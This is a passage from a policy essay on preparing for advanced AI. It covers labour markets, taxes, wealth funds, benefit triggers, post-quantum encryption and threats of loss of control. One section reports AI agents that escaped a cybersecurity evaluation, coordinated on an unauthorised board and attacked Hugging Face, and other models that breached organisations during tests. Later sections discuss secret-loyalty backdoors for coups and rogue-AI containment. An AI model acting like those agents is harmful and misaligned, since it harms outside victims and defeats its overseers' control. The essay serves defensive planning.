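| People always have enough harder tasks to move to | Can keep rising | Korinek and Suh |
| AI is only a moderate substitute for labour | Rise, while the labour share falls | *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* |
| AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing | Level off at the cost of replicating the work | Restrepo |
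| Automation outpaces investment, or AI masters every human task | Collapse | Korinek and Suh |

A superintelligence would leave people few harder cognitive tasks to move to. Wages would then depend mainly on how long it took to automate physical work and how much computing power was needed to replace a person.

### The labour market in 2026

American data do not yet show a general loss of jobs to AI, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations 19% below that of their peers. The two findings are compatible. If people of that age held a tenth of all jobs, and a fifth of their jobs were in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would amount to about 0.4% of national employment, and less if some of those affected found other work.

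Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory reviewed 18 months of the company's research in July and saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work on a task for hours.

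AI may not have caused the whole gap among young workers. Higher interest rates and a slump in software hiring could also have hurt beginners in the same occupations. If AI is the main cause, the gap should eventually appear among older workers and in occupations that adopted AI later.

### Taxes when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that revenue from labour taxes may shrink just when more people need support. Suppose national income is 100, workers receive 60 of it, and the government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. It collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital. If AI doubles national income but reduces labour income to 40, total revenue rises from 24 to 36. But revenue falls from 24% to 18% of national income, and two thirds of the revenue now comes from owners of capital, some of whom can move their money abroad.

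Korinek and Lockwood propose changing taxation in two stages. First, governments would rely more on taxing what people consume. Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most of the economy's value and use more and more of its resources, so a tax on human consumption would miss much of the economy. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems. They compare this with harvesting a growing resource, since taking more today leaves less to grow. The best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future.

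*The future of tax policy* (2026) distinguishes AI used for final services from AI used for productive investment. A government could tax the AI companion that a household pays for but not the AI that a factory uses to design machines. A flat tax on every chip or token would fall on both uses and slow the growth expected to pay for everything else.

Growth alone may help public budgets less than it seems. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from official projections in which American federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. If AI added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone gained in proportion, debt would end up 39 points lower. But 30 of those points come from spending that fails to keep up with incomes, including the pensions of people who have already retired,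 and Congress might well decide to raise that spending. Even the paper's most severe scenario, in which 6% of workers are displaced and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, is mild compared with AI doing most of the work.

### What OpenAI and Amodei propose

OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, contains twenty ideas, including a public wealth fund, new taxes, automatic benefits, portable benefits and trials of a shorter working week. OpenAI describes them as "early and exploratory" in its introduction to the paper (2026).

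Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, begins with measurement, then turns to incentives that slow job losses. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could pay for it. He would accept some inefficiency from measures that protect jobs, because he expects growth from AI to offset it. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), published with the essay, ties its measures to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks.

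| Measure | OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic | No-regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better labour statistics | Not among the twenty ideas | First priority | Yes |
| Automatic benefits | Cash, training and wage insurance | Longer unemployment benefits | Yes, if the trigger works, since ordinary recessions also call for them |
| Portable benefits | Health care, pensions and training | Not in the framework | Probably, depending on who pays |
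| Trials of a 32-hour week | At full pay | Not in the framework | Trials yes, a permanent rule no |
| Wage insurance | Part of the safety net | From the first tier | Uncertain, because trials disagree |
| Rewards for keeping workers | Incentives linked to wages | Tax credits for several years | No |
| Public wealth fund | For every citizen | An option in the third tier, with personal capital accounts earlier | No |
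| New taxes on capital and AI | Capital gains, AI profits and automated labour | Options in the third tier | Drafting yes, enacting no |
| Universal basic income | Not among the twenty ideas | An option in the third tier | No |

The two companies differ most over pace. OpenAI wants to widen access to AI and expand the electricity grid faster. Anthropic would support rules that slow the replacement of workers once unemployment reaches about 10%, if those rules apply to every firm.

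Portable benefits follow a worker from one job to the next. Many Americans get health insurance from their employer, so a layoff can leave them without insurance as well as pay. Making insurance portable would help people who change jobs for any reason. But somebody still has to pay the contributions, which is difficult for people with several small clients and harder for people with no work.

NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* reports that OpenAI wants employers and unions to test a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and to make it permanent if output and service hold up. Paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours' work makes each hour 25% more expensive, and output per hour must rise by 25% to keep total output the same. Firms that expect to manage this are the most likely to volunteer, so the trials would show better results than a general rule would produce.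 A fairer trial would choose at random which of the volunteers start first. If output didn't hold up, a permanent rule would give employers another reason to replace people with AI.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, but the Canadian and German evidence it cites is less encouraging. Tax credits for employers that keep workers can preserve jobs during a temporary shock but may also prop up weak firms. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the shock is permanent, because they tie income more closely to employment.

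### What a wealth fund could pay

OpenAI's fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns directly to citizens. AI companies would provide some of the initial money, according to The Next Web (2026), but The Decoder reports that OpenAI leaves the financing for policymakers and companies to work out. Senator Sanders, who sponsored the superintelligence ban, argues for taking ownership stakes in AI companies by law (*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). His office estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

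A fund of size *F* that pays out a fraction *r* each year to *N* adults gives each of them *rF*/*N*. If there are 270 million American adults and median full-time earnings are $60,000, both round figures, a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% would give each adult about $1,300 a year, or about 2% of those earnings. Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund pays each resident a similar amount, around $1,000, according to Prospect. Replacing a substantial share of earnings would take a much larger fund.

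| Share of median earnings replaced | Payment per adult | Annual cost | Fund needed at 5% | Fund needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $1.6 trillion | $32 trillion | $54 trillion |
| 25% | $15,000 | $4.1 trillion | $81 trillion | $135 trillion |
| 50% | $30,000 | $8.1 trillion | $162 trillion | $270 trillion |

A payment worth half of median earnings would need a fund about 23 times as large as the one Sanders proposes, or more than five years of current American GDP. If his fund grew by 20% a year after payouts, it would reach that size in about 17 years. Paying the same amount only to the neediest tenth of adults would need a fund of $16 trillion, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

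Smaller schemes would pay very little. Sam Altman has suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake yielding 5% a year would bring each adult about $9 a year. The Fulcrum considers a one-off stake inadequate and proposes that the government continually borrow money to invest. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4% and earned 6%, the gain would be $74 per adult a year. If the investments lost 30% of their value, taxpayers would still owe the full $1 trillion.

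Fortune (2026) asks how a fund would earn income from fast-growing companies that need all their cash. If they paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares every year to make its payments. Government ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a regulator that restricted a dangerous product would reduce the public's dividend.

The best argument for a fund is that it works as insurance, since it would probably gain most if profits rose at the expense of wages. But competition could pass the gains from AI to customers through lower prices, so AI shares might fall even as jobs disappeared. OpenAI's diversified fund would be less exposed to that risk than one that held only AI companies. Neither fund is a no-regret measure, because the public would lose money if it paid for shares that later performed poorly.

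### An automatic trigger and how it could go wrong

The United States already has a rough version of automatic benefits in a 1970 programme that extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic points out that the programme's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Many states also use outdated computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Replacing those systems is worthwhile whether or not superintelligence arrives, and no trigger will help much until states do it.

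A simple national trigger could work as follows:

1. Each month, the statistics agency calculates the average unemployment rate over the past three months.
2. If the average is at least one percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months, every state extends unemployment benefits by 26 weeks.
3. The extension ends when the average has stayed within half a point of that earlier low for six months.
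4. If this has not happened after two years, Congress must vote on longer-term support.

The trigger could fire even if AI isn't causing the unemployment. The economist Claudia Sahm designed a similar recession indicator with a threshold of half a percentage point. It crossed that threshold in July 2024, partly because more people had started looking for work, and no recession followed. Anthropic's 10% threshold has the same weakness. American unemployment reached 10% in 1983 and 2009, according to Gizmodo, and went well above it in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Extending benefits would have made sense on all three occasions, but restricting the use of AI would not, so a government should require evidence that AI is responsible before it triggers measures like that.

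The trigger could also fail to fire when AI displaces workers. At an unemployment rate of 4.2%, 42 of every 1,000 people in the labour force are unemployed. If AI displaces another 20 and they all look for work, the rate rises to 6.2% and the trigger fires. If 12 of them give up looking, official statistics no longer count those 12 in the labour force. The rate is then 50 out of 988, or 5.1%, and the trigger does not fire, although just as many people have lost their jobs. The trigger might also not fire if unemployment rose slowly. A rise of 0.8 points a year for five years would nearly double the rate without ever putting it a full point above its low of the previous twelve months.

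The trigger would catch both cases if it also fired when the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs fell by one percentage point over two years. If about 80% of that age group has jobs and displacement is evenly spread, the share would fall by about 1.7 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second. This second condition could also cause false alarms, for example if more parents choose to stay at home because of a generous new parental benefit.

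Workers should not have to prove that AI took their job before they can get help. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI for proposing help with "industry-specific displacement", which recalls the narrow rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The cause would be even harder to prove with AI, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

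### Objections to these plans

With unemployment at 4.2%, the plans may be premature, and slow adoption could give existing institutions decades to adjust. These are good reasons not to enact a basic income or a tax on automated labour now, but much weaker reasons to delay better statistics and working benefit offices, which take years to build. Anthropic also wants to expand personal capital accounts early, because savings need time to grow. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 after eighteen years but only about $1,280 after five. Early accounts could help today's children, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, they would do little for a 45-year-old who lost a job in 2029.

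Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained how to pay for permanent income support. A commenter on OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls the wealth fund circular, because the job losses that make it necessary would also shrink the tax base that has to fund it. That is true only if governments keep relying on wages for revenue. Paying every adult $30,000 would cost about 26% of current American GDP but 13% if AI doubled output, so the payment would be easiest to afford in the economy that most needed it. The dangerous case is heavy job losses with little growth. For a fiscal crisis, Anthropic suggests measures that need no new spending, such as regulatory changes, but these could not replace millions of incomes.

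The plans are also mainly for rich countries, and neither includes large transfers between countries. A fund that owned American AI companies would pay Americans, while a call-centre worker in Manila might lose a job to the same companies and receive nothing. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announces $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and stresses the needs of poorer countries, but the money is for research, pilots and institutions and could not support incomes on a large scale. Poorer countries could build payment systems now and tax AI services where customers use them, even if the supplier is abroad. Those taxes would raise little, however, if AI destroyed the jobs whose wages had paid for the services.

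Finally, the proposals may benefit the companies that make them. Fortune (2026) reports that critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company can gain goodwill by endorsing a distant wealth fund while resisting rules that would bind it today, and a government that owned its shares might regulate it less strictly. But several of the measures would cost AI companies money, and Brookings notes that elected officials and independent scholars support similar ones. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share of tax, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that it has committed $350 million to research and fellowships. Support for a bill with a specific tax rate and starting date would be stronger evidence of good faith.

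The economic research also has links to the AI industry. Restrepo and Korinek both sit on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, Korinek without pay. Both disclose this, and Korinek's working paper states that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Their models are public, so an economist who distrusts the connection can change an assumption and work out the effect on wages, as *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* does.

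## Preparing for sudden shocks and for concentrated power

Sudden shocks and concentrated power call for different preparations from job losses, and some of these take longer to build than a benefits system. Unemployment benefits that start after months of rising job losses can't help a hospital whose computers suddenly stop working, and they don't protect citizens from a government that no longer needs their labour or obedience.

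### Avoid, defend or remedy

A government can try to prevent harm by controlling who builds and obtains advanced AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that this becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want societies to adapt as well, which means reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, but adaptation doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology.

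In this method, a society identifies a harmful use of AI, chooses a response and carries it out, then repeats these steps as the technology changes. The response can make the harmful use less likely, defend against it so that an attempt does little damage, or remedy the damage afterwards.

Criminals might use AI to find flaws in hospital software, lock patient records and demand a ransom. To prevent such attacks, AI companies can refuse to help with them and close suspicious accounts, and police can make ransoms harder to collect. Hospitals can defend themselves by using AI to find the flaws first, fixing them quickly and keeping medical equipment on a separate network from office email. To limit the harm if an attack succeeds, they can keep copies of records offline, practise working on paper and arrange for nearby hospitals to take urgent patients.

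The effects of these measures multiply. If criminals plan *N* attacks, avoidance prevents a fraction *a* of them, defence stops a fraction *d* of the rest, and each successful attack costs *h* days of normal service, then

days lost = *N* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*) × *h*

The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Planned attacks | Avoided | Stopped by defence | Days lost per success | Total days lost |
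|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 20 | 20,000 |
| All three measures | 1,000 | 30% | 80% | 5 | 700 |
| AI makes attacks ten times as common | 10,000 | 30% | 80% | 5 | 7,000 |
| AI also helps attackers get past defences | 10,000 | 30% | 50% | 5 | 17,500 |
| Hospitals use AI to improve their defences | 10,000 | 30% | 98% | 5 | 700 |

Once attacks are ten times as common, hospitals must stop 98% of them just to return to 700 lost days. Better remedies are often easier to plan than better prevention. Offline records, for example, help however the attackers got in. They would also help after a fire, so they are probably worth having whether or not attacks increase.

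Bernardi and colleagues apply the same framework to cases where people lose control to AI decision-makers. A benefits agency, for instance, could avoid the problem by having people make some of the decisions, defend against it by letting claimants appeal to a human official, and remedy it by keeping enough trained staff to run the system without AI.

### How long defenders have

Hospitals need time to install new defences. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, calls the time available an "adaptation buffer", the interval between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability out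 of most people's hands.

One way to estimate a buffer is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), and at about three months on average in a 2025 analysis that used a broader index of capabilities. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made a similar estimate for hacking. It expected the hacking abilities of restricted models to become broadly available "within the year", according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. That is about six months if the alliance meant the calendar year, and up to twelve if it did not.

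If hospitals need nine months to replace vulnerable software, they would have three months to spare with a twelve-month buffer but would be exposed for six months with a three-month one. They also need to know that the buffer has started. If a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability and tells nobody for two months, defenders get only one month of a three-month buffer.

Cost can lengthen the buffer against poorer attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that running costs fall tenfold each year. At that rate, an attack that first needs $50,000 of computing would cost $500 two years later, but a rich gang or a foreign state wouldn't have to wait. If someone stole the model's weights, the buffer would no longer delay them. The lag on general tests is also only a rough guide to the lag on any single dangerous ability.

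Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. But some systems take much longer than a year to secure, so their owners have to start before anyone demonstrates the capability.

### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

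The move to quantum-resistant encryption is an example of preparing early. Secure websites, payments and software updates rely on public-key cryptography such as RSA, which depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A powerful enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve them. No machine that powerful exists yet. The largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Google and some others think a code-breaking machine could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*.

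It would be too late to start replacing today's encryption once a quantum computer can break it. Previous changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), because organisations must replace software, certificates and sometimes hardware. Spies can also copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it. Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* that some information is therefore at risk before such a computer exists.

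The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple test. Data is in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Here *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration will take, and *z* is the number of years until somebody can break today's encryption. Suppose *y* is eight and *z* is ten. A clinic that sends a medical record tomorrow may want it to stay secret for 20 years, but a spy who copies it when it is sent could read it for the last ten of those years. Bank card details that need to stay secret for three years would be at risk only if someone sent them in the final year of the migration.

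American agencies began preparing without knowing *z*. In 2016, NIST started its project to choose new standards (Chen, 2026, *Securing the future*). Nearly two years before NIST published its first three final standards in August 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2022) told owners of military and intelligence systems what they would need.

A presidential order of June 2026 requires the most sensitive federal systems to adopt new ways of agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports a 2035 target for the full federal transition. Under NIST's road map, anyone who uses the old public-key methods after 2030 must accept some risk, and NIST's standards will forbid those methods after 2035. The government has estimated that the transition will cost $7.1 billion,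 excluding national security systems.

Officials can support this plan whether they expect a quantum computer in 2029 or in 2045. Some of the money would be wasted if the machine never arrived, so the plan isn't strictly a no-regret measure. Preparing for superintelligence is harder because the threat is less clear. Since Peter Shor published his quantum factoring algorithm in 1994, mathematicians have known which problems a quantum computer would solve, so they could design replacement cryptography and try to break it. Nobody has a comparable description of what a superintelligence could do.

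### The new standards and the statements of late 2026

The replacements may have weaknesses too. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about structured lattices. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than known methods once the problems are large enough.

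An algorithm can have this advantage and still be useless against real keys. Suppose the old method needs 2^(*n*/10) steps for a problem of size *n*, and the new one needs 2^((log₂ *n*)³). These formulas are invented, but the second has the same general form as the new algorithm's running time. At size 1,024, the new method is far slower, needing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps compared with about 2¹⁰² for the old one. The new method is faster at size 131,072, where it needs 2⁴⁹¹³ steps and the old one needs about 2¹³¹⁰⁷.

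Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). It added that they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Outside experts agreed that the attack was impractical. Researchers who reviewed the work told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes actually used, the attack would take far more computing power than the best attacks already known, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

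On 2 December, American agencies issued two statements that seemed to conflict. The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes security researcher Steve Povolny, who thinks the statements address different questions. An attack that nobody can carry out today may still endanger data that must stay secret for decades.

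The agencies also said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the agencies did not say which cryptography was affected. They could have meant the new lattice standards, which many services already use, but outsiders cannot rule out a further secret discovery. Secrecy may be sensible while engineers repair a flaw, but it leaves other organisations unsure how quickly to act.

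Nobody in authority abandoned the new standards in response. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies urged organisations to adopt them "as soon as possible" in a joint statement carried by ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). NIST reaffirmed its confidence in them on 3 December and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its timetable, with the highest-priority work due by 1 January 2031, and advised most users to take a "measured approach".

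The migration to post-quantum encryption is far from complete. Such encryption protected 73% of human traffic through Cloudflare's network in late 2026, up from just over half in October 2025, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. But one report cited by ITPro found that only 27% of companies were on course to install the necessary protection in time. A browser can update itself, but the component that checks whether a device's built-in software is genuine may be impossible to change after purchase. The NSA therefore wants buyers of national security systems to specify the new methods now and plan to replace hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

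The cryptographers' panel recommends hybrid and agile systems. Hybrid systems combine two methods with different mathematical foundations, so an attacker must break both. Agile systems let engineers replace one method without rebuilding everything else. If each of two methods had a 5% chance of failing within a decade, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real risk is probably higher, because an AI good enough at mathematics to break one might also break the other. Agility would still help in that case if a sound replacement existed.

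### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be confined to an OpenAI test of their cybersecurity skills. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

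The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. Anthropic took longer in a separate case. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

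These delays suggest that developers should monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones, since many harmless-looking messages can together form a plan. Victims also need a quick way to ask every major laboratory whether it is running a test that matches the attack. With a shared, confidential register of risky evaluations, they could find out in minutes, although the register would need strong security because it would interest attackers.

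Disclosure improved over the following weeks. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published detailed reports on 26 August, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Those reports help other laboratories avoid the same mistake. But six weeks is far too long to wait in an emergency where an AI is still spreading. If an escaped system doubled its number of copies every day, one copy would become 512 in nine days, the time between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery of it.

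### Emergency plans for loss of control

A plan for loss of control has to settle in advance who can act. Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), divide the work into detection, escalation and containment. They want governments and developers to agree on warning signs and lines of communication before an incident. A plan on that model could work as follows:

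1. Monitoring software or an employee notices a listed warning sign, such as an AI copying its own weights or communicating through a forbidden channel.
2. A duty officer at the laboratory cuts the system's network access, cancels its passwords and preserves the logs, without waiting for the chief executive.
3. The laboratory informs a government office that is open at all hours, which warns likely victims and other countries.
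4. Cloud companies search for copies and for accounts the system may have opened.
5. Investigators from outside the laboratory decide whether it is safe to restart.

The second step is the most valuable because it comes before the system has spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, examines what governments could do after that, including shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. All of these could do enormous damage or fail. Hospitals, water companies and food suppliers depend on the networks a government might shut down, so they would need to practise operating without them.

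Laboratories should rehearse the plan with a harmless system and publish how long each step took. False alarms will happen, and a duty officer who expects to lose their job over one will hesitate to raise the alarm. Legislators' concern is that a president could use the power to seize data centres or shut down networks to silence opponents. They could make the emergency powers expire after a few days unless a court or parliament renews them.

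### How a small group could seize a state

Seizing a state by force normally takes help from many people. In August 1991, hardliners detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in seizing power. A head of state could insist on military and police AI that obeys him personally. A developer, or a spy inside the company, could give a model a secret loyalty that remains after the model is sold to the army. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. With such help, they could stage a coup, build their own armed force, or remove the checks on an elected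 government one at a time.

Suppose a coup succeeds only if 20 units all obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that every unit obeys is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model control all 20 units, they may all make the same decision, which would raise the chance to 90%. Such a force would protect the state better than most armies if the model reliably respected the law, but would give it no protection if the model had the wrong loyalty.

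A ruler could use the same systems to stay in power. Officials who resigned in protest would no longer slow the government down, and automated surveillance could find opponents before they organised.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments set rules against using AI for coups, and train models to refuse such requests. They want independent auditors to test models for secret loyalties, and security teams to prevent any individual from secretly altering them. They also recommend that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Under their proposals, courts, legislators and other agencies would have access to powerful AI too, so that the executive would not have a monopoly on good advice.

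Each safeguard has a weakness. An AI that refuses illegal orders must judge what is illegal, and it is less obedient than many people concerned about loss of control would like. A reasonable compromise is to let it refuse and report an order but never take action against the person who gave it. A ruler who controls the training could remove the refusals, so auditors would have to check the model after every change. Buying AI systems from three suppliers helps little if one official can give orders to all three.

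Releasing a model's weights to everyone would end the executive's monopoly, but society would lose the time it has to prepare before the model's capabilities spread. Giving a parliament and its auditors supervised access reduces the danger of a coup without giving criminals the model. It would not help where the ruling party already controls those bodies.

No one has staged a coup with advanced AI, so the evidence comes from coups that depended on people. Soldiers and officials have stopped real attempts by refusing to take part. The evidence is weaker on how well AI could replace them. A state that keeps human crews in most of its tanks would be safer for longer, since those crews could refuse orders.

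### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and spread ideas. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. People would lose power gradually, as each firm or ministry chose the option that worked best for it at the time.

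The changes could reinforce one another. A government that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies and less to keep voters healthy and educated. The companies could use some of their wealth to influence laws, while AI-written news and entertainment gradually make the new arrangement seem normal. People may be materially comfortable throughout and still be unable to change the system.

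People may keep formal authority after losing real influence. An official who reviews 200 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. With 2,000 recommendations, the official has about 14 seconds for each and can do little except approve them.

States that live on oil money are a partial comparison because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that oil wealth tended to make states less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it stayed one. So a state can keep serving people whose taxes it hardly needs, particularly when strong institutions come first. However, an automated state might not need the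 human soldiers, police and clerks that even an oil state depends on.

Another objection is that people don't have to be useful to keep their rights. Pensioners have considerable political influence although most no longer work, and shareholders can live on the profits of companies they could never run. AI advisers could also help citizens defend their interests. These are good reasons to protect voting rights and spread ownership widely while people still have bargaining power. They are less reassuring about the long term, because pensioners live in societies that still need their children's work, and rights depend on courts and police to enforce them.

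Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence, limiting excessive AI influence and strengthening people's control over institutions. A government could publish the share of its revenue that comes from human earnings, how often officials overrule AI, and what happens when they do. It could also require important agencies to run for a week each year without their main AI system. An agency that can't do this has no practical ability to switch the system off. But companies and countries that keep people involved may fall behind those that don't, so some limits would need international agreement.

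### Resilience against a far more capable adversary

The AI Futures Project compares ordinary controls to a strong password used against a national intelligence service, and the comparison also applies to resilience. Suppose an attacker must get past three defences, and each independently stops 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a far more capable attacker beats each defence 90% of the time, about 73% of its attempts succeed. A superintelligence might also find a flaw that all three defences share. No remedy would help if the first successful attack killed everyone or took permanent control.

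This is a strong objection to relying on resilience alone. But many dangers will come earlier, from people using AI well short of superintelligence. Offline records and tested emergency plans would reduce the harm from these. Even a very capable AI would begin with limited money, machines and access. Sound encryption and well-protected laboratories could force it to take more steps, which would give people more chances to notice. Defenders can also use AI, and they have an advantage as long as their systems are at least as good as the attacker's and they get to use them first.

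That advantage disappears if the most capable system in the world is the adversary. Resilience can make a society harder for an AI to defeat, but nobody knows how much harder. Governments could start to find out by testing their defences against attackers who have a better AI model than the defenders. If a modestly better model could defeat most defences, the case for pacing or prohibition would be much stronger.

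## Writing a plan that can be corrected

A government that tested its defences against a better AI model might discover that much of its planning was based on a mistake. Some critics would say it should have expected this, because nobody knows enough to plan a change as large as the transition to superintelligence. This objection is much older than AI, and its best versions come from writers who were arguing about socialism, social reform and the work of civil servants.

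### The knowledge objections

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is always scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns passing circumstances, such as a half-empty cargo ship or an idle machine. A central planner would receive these facts late, as statistics that leave out the useful detail. Prices are a better way to coordinate people who each know only a little. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

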